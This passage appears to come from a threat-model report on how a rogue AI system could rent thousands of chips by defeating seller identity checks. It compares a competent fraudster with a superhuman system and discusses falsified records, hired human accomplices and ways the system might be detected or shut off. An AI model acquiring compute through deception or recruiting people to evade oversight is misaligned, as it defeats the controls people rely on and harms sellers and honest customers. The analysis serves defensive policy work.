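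| | Competent fraudster | Far beyond human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Delay to one machine | None at the least strict sellers, perhaps days if all sellers check | Probably hours |
| Delay to 1,000 chips | Weeks or months | Perhaps days |
| Added cost | Significant if machines are found quickly | Negligible |
| Traces left with sellers | Failed checks, reused documents, payment records | Few, and perhaps falsified |

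These are judgements, and the right-hand column is especially uncertain. The system would still face some limits that it couldn't get around by deceiving people. It couldn't create chips, and most existing chips are already in use. If it took control of 10,000 of them, paying customers would lose capacity and complain. Electricity meters that the system couldn't access would show machines working when the seller's records listed them as idle. A seller might then notice within days that something was wrong, but might not know what it was.

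In an emergency, governments could order sellers to disconnect every customer they couldn't confirm in person. With good customer records, sellers would know whom to reconnect first. The order would still interrupt service for thousands of honest businesses, and machines in countries that refused to take part would keep running.

### When people help

Human accomplices would help the weaker system a great deal. An accomplice has a real face and passport, and can open a bank account or greet a visitor at an office. Some might help knowingly, for money or out of conviction, while others might think they were working for an ordinary company. Qu and colleagues note that agents can already hire people through online marketplaces.

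The number of people an AI system would need depends on the limits sellers set. If each verified person could rent only one eight-chip machine, the system would need 1,250 people to get 10,000 chips. Recruiting and paying that many without anyone reporting it would be very difficult. If a company could rent 1,000 chips after passing the usual checks, the system would need only ten company directors.

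Accomplices would mostly save the stronger system time, since it could probably get past the checks without them. But they could also do physical work that hacking can't, such as installing chips in a building or repairing a broken machine. Over months, this help might let the system stop renting altogether.

Accomplices also make it easier to find a system of either kind. They can be careless, fall out with their employer or go to the police. A seller that has recorded an accomplice's real name gives investigators someone to question, even if that person has dealt with their employer only by email.
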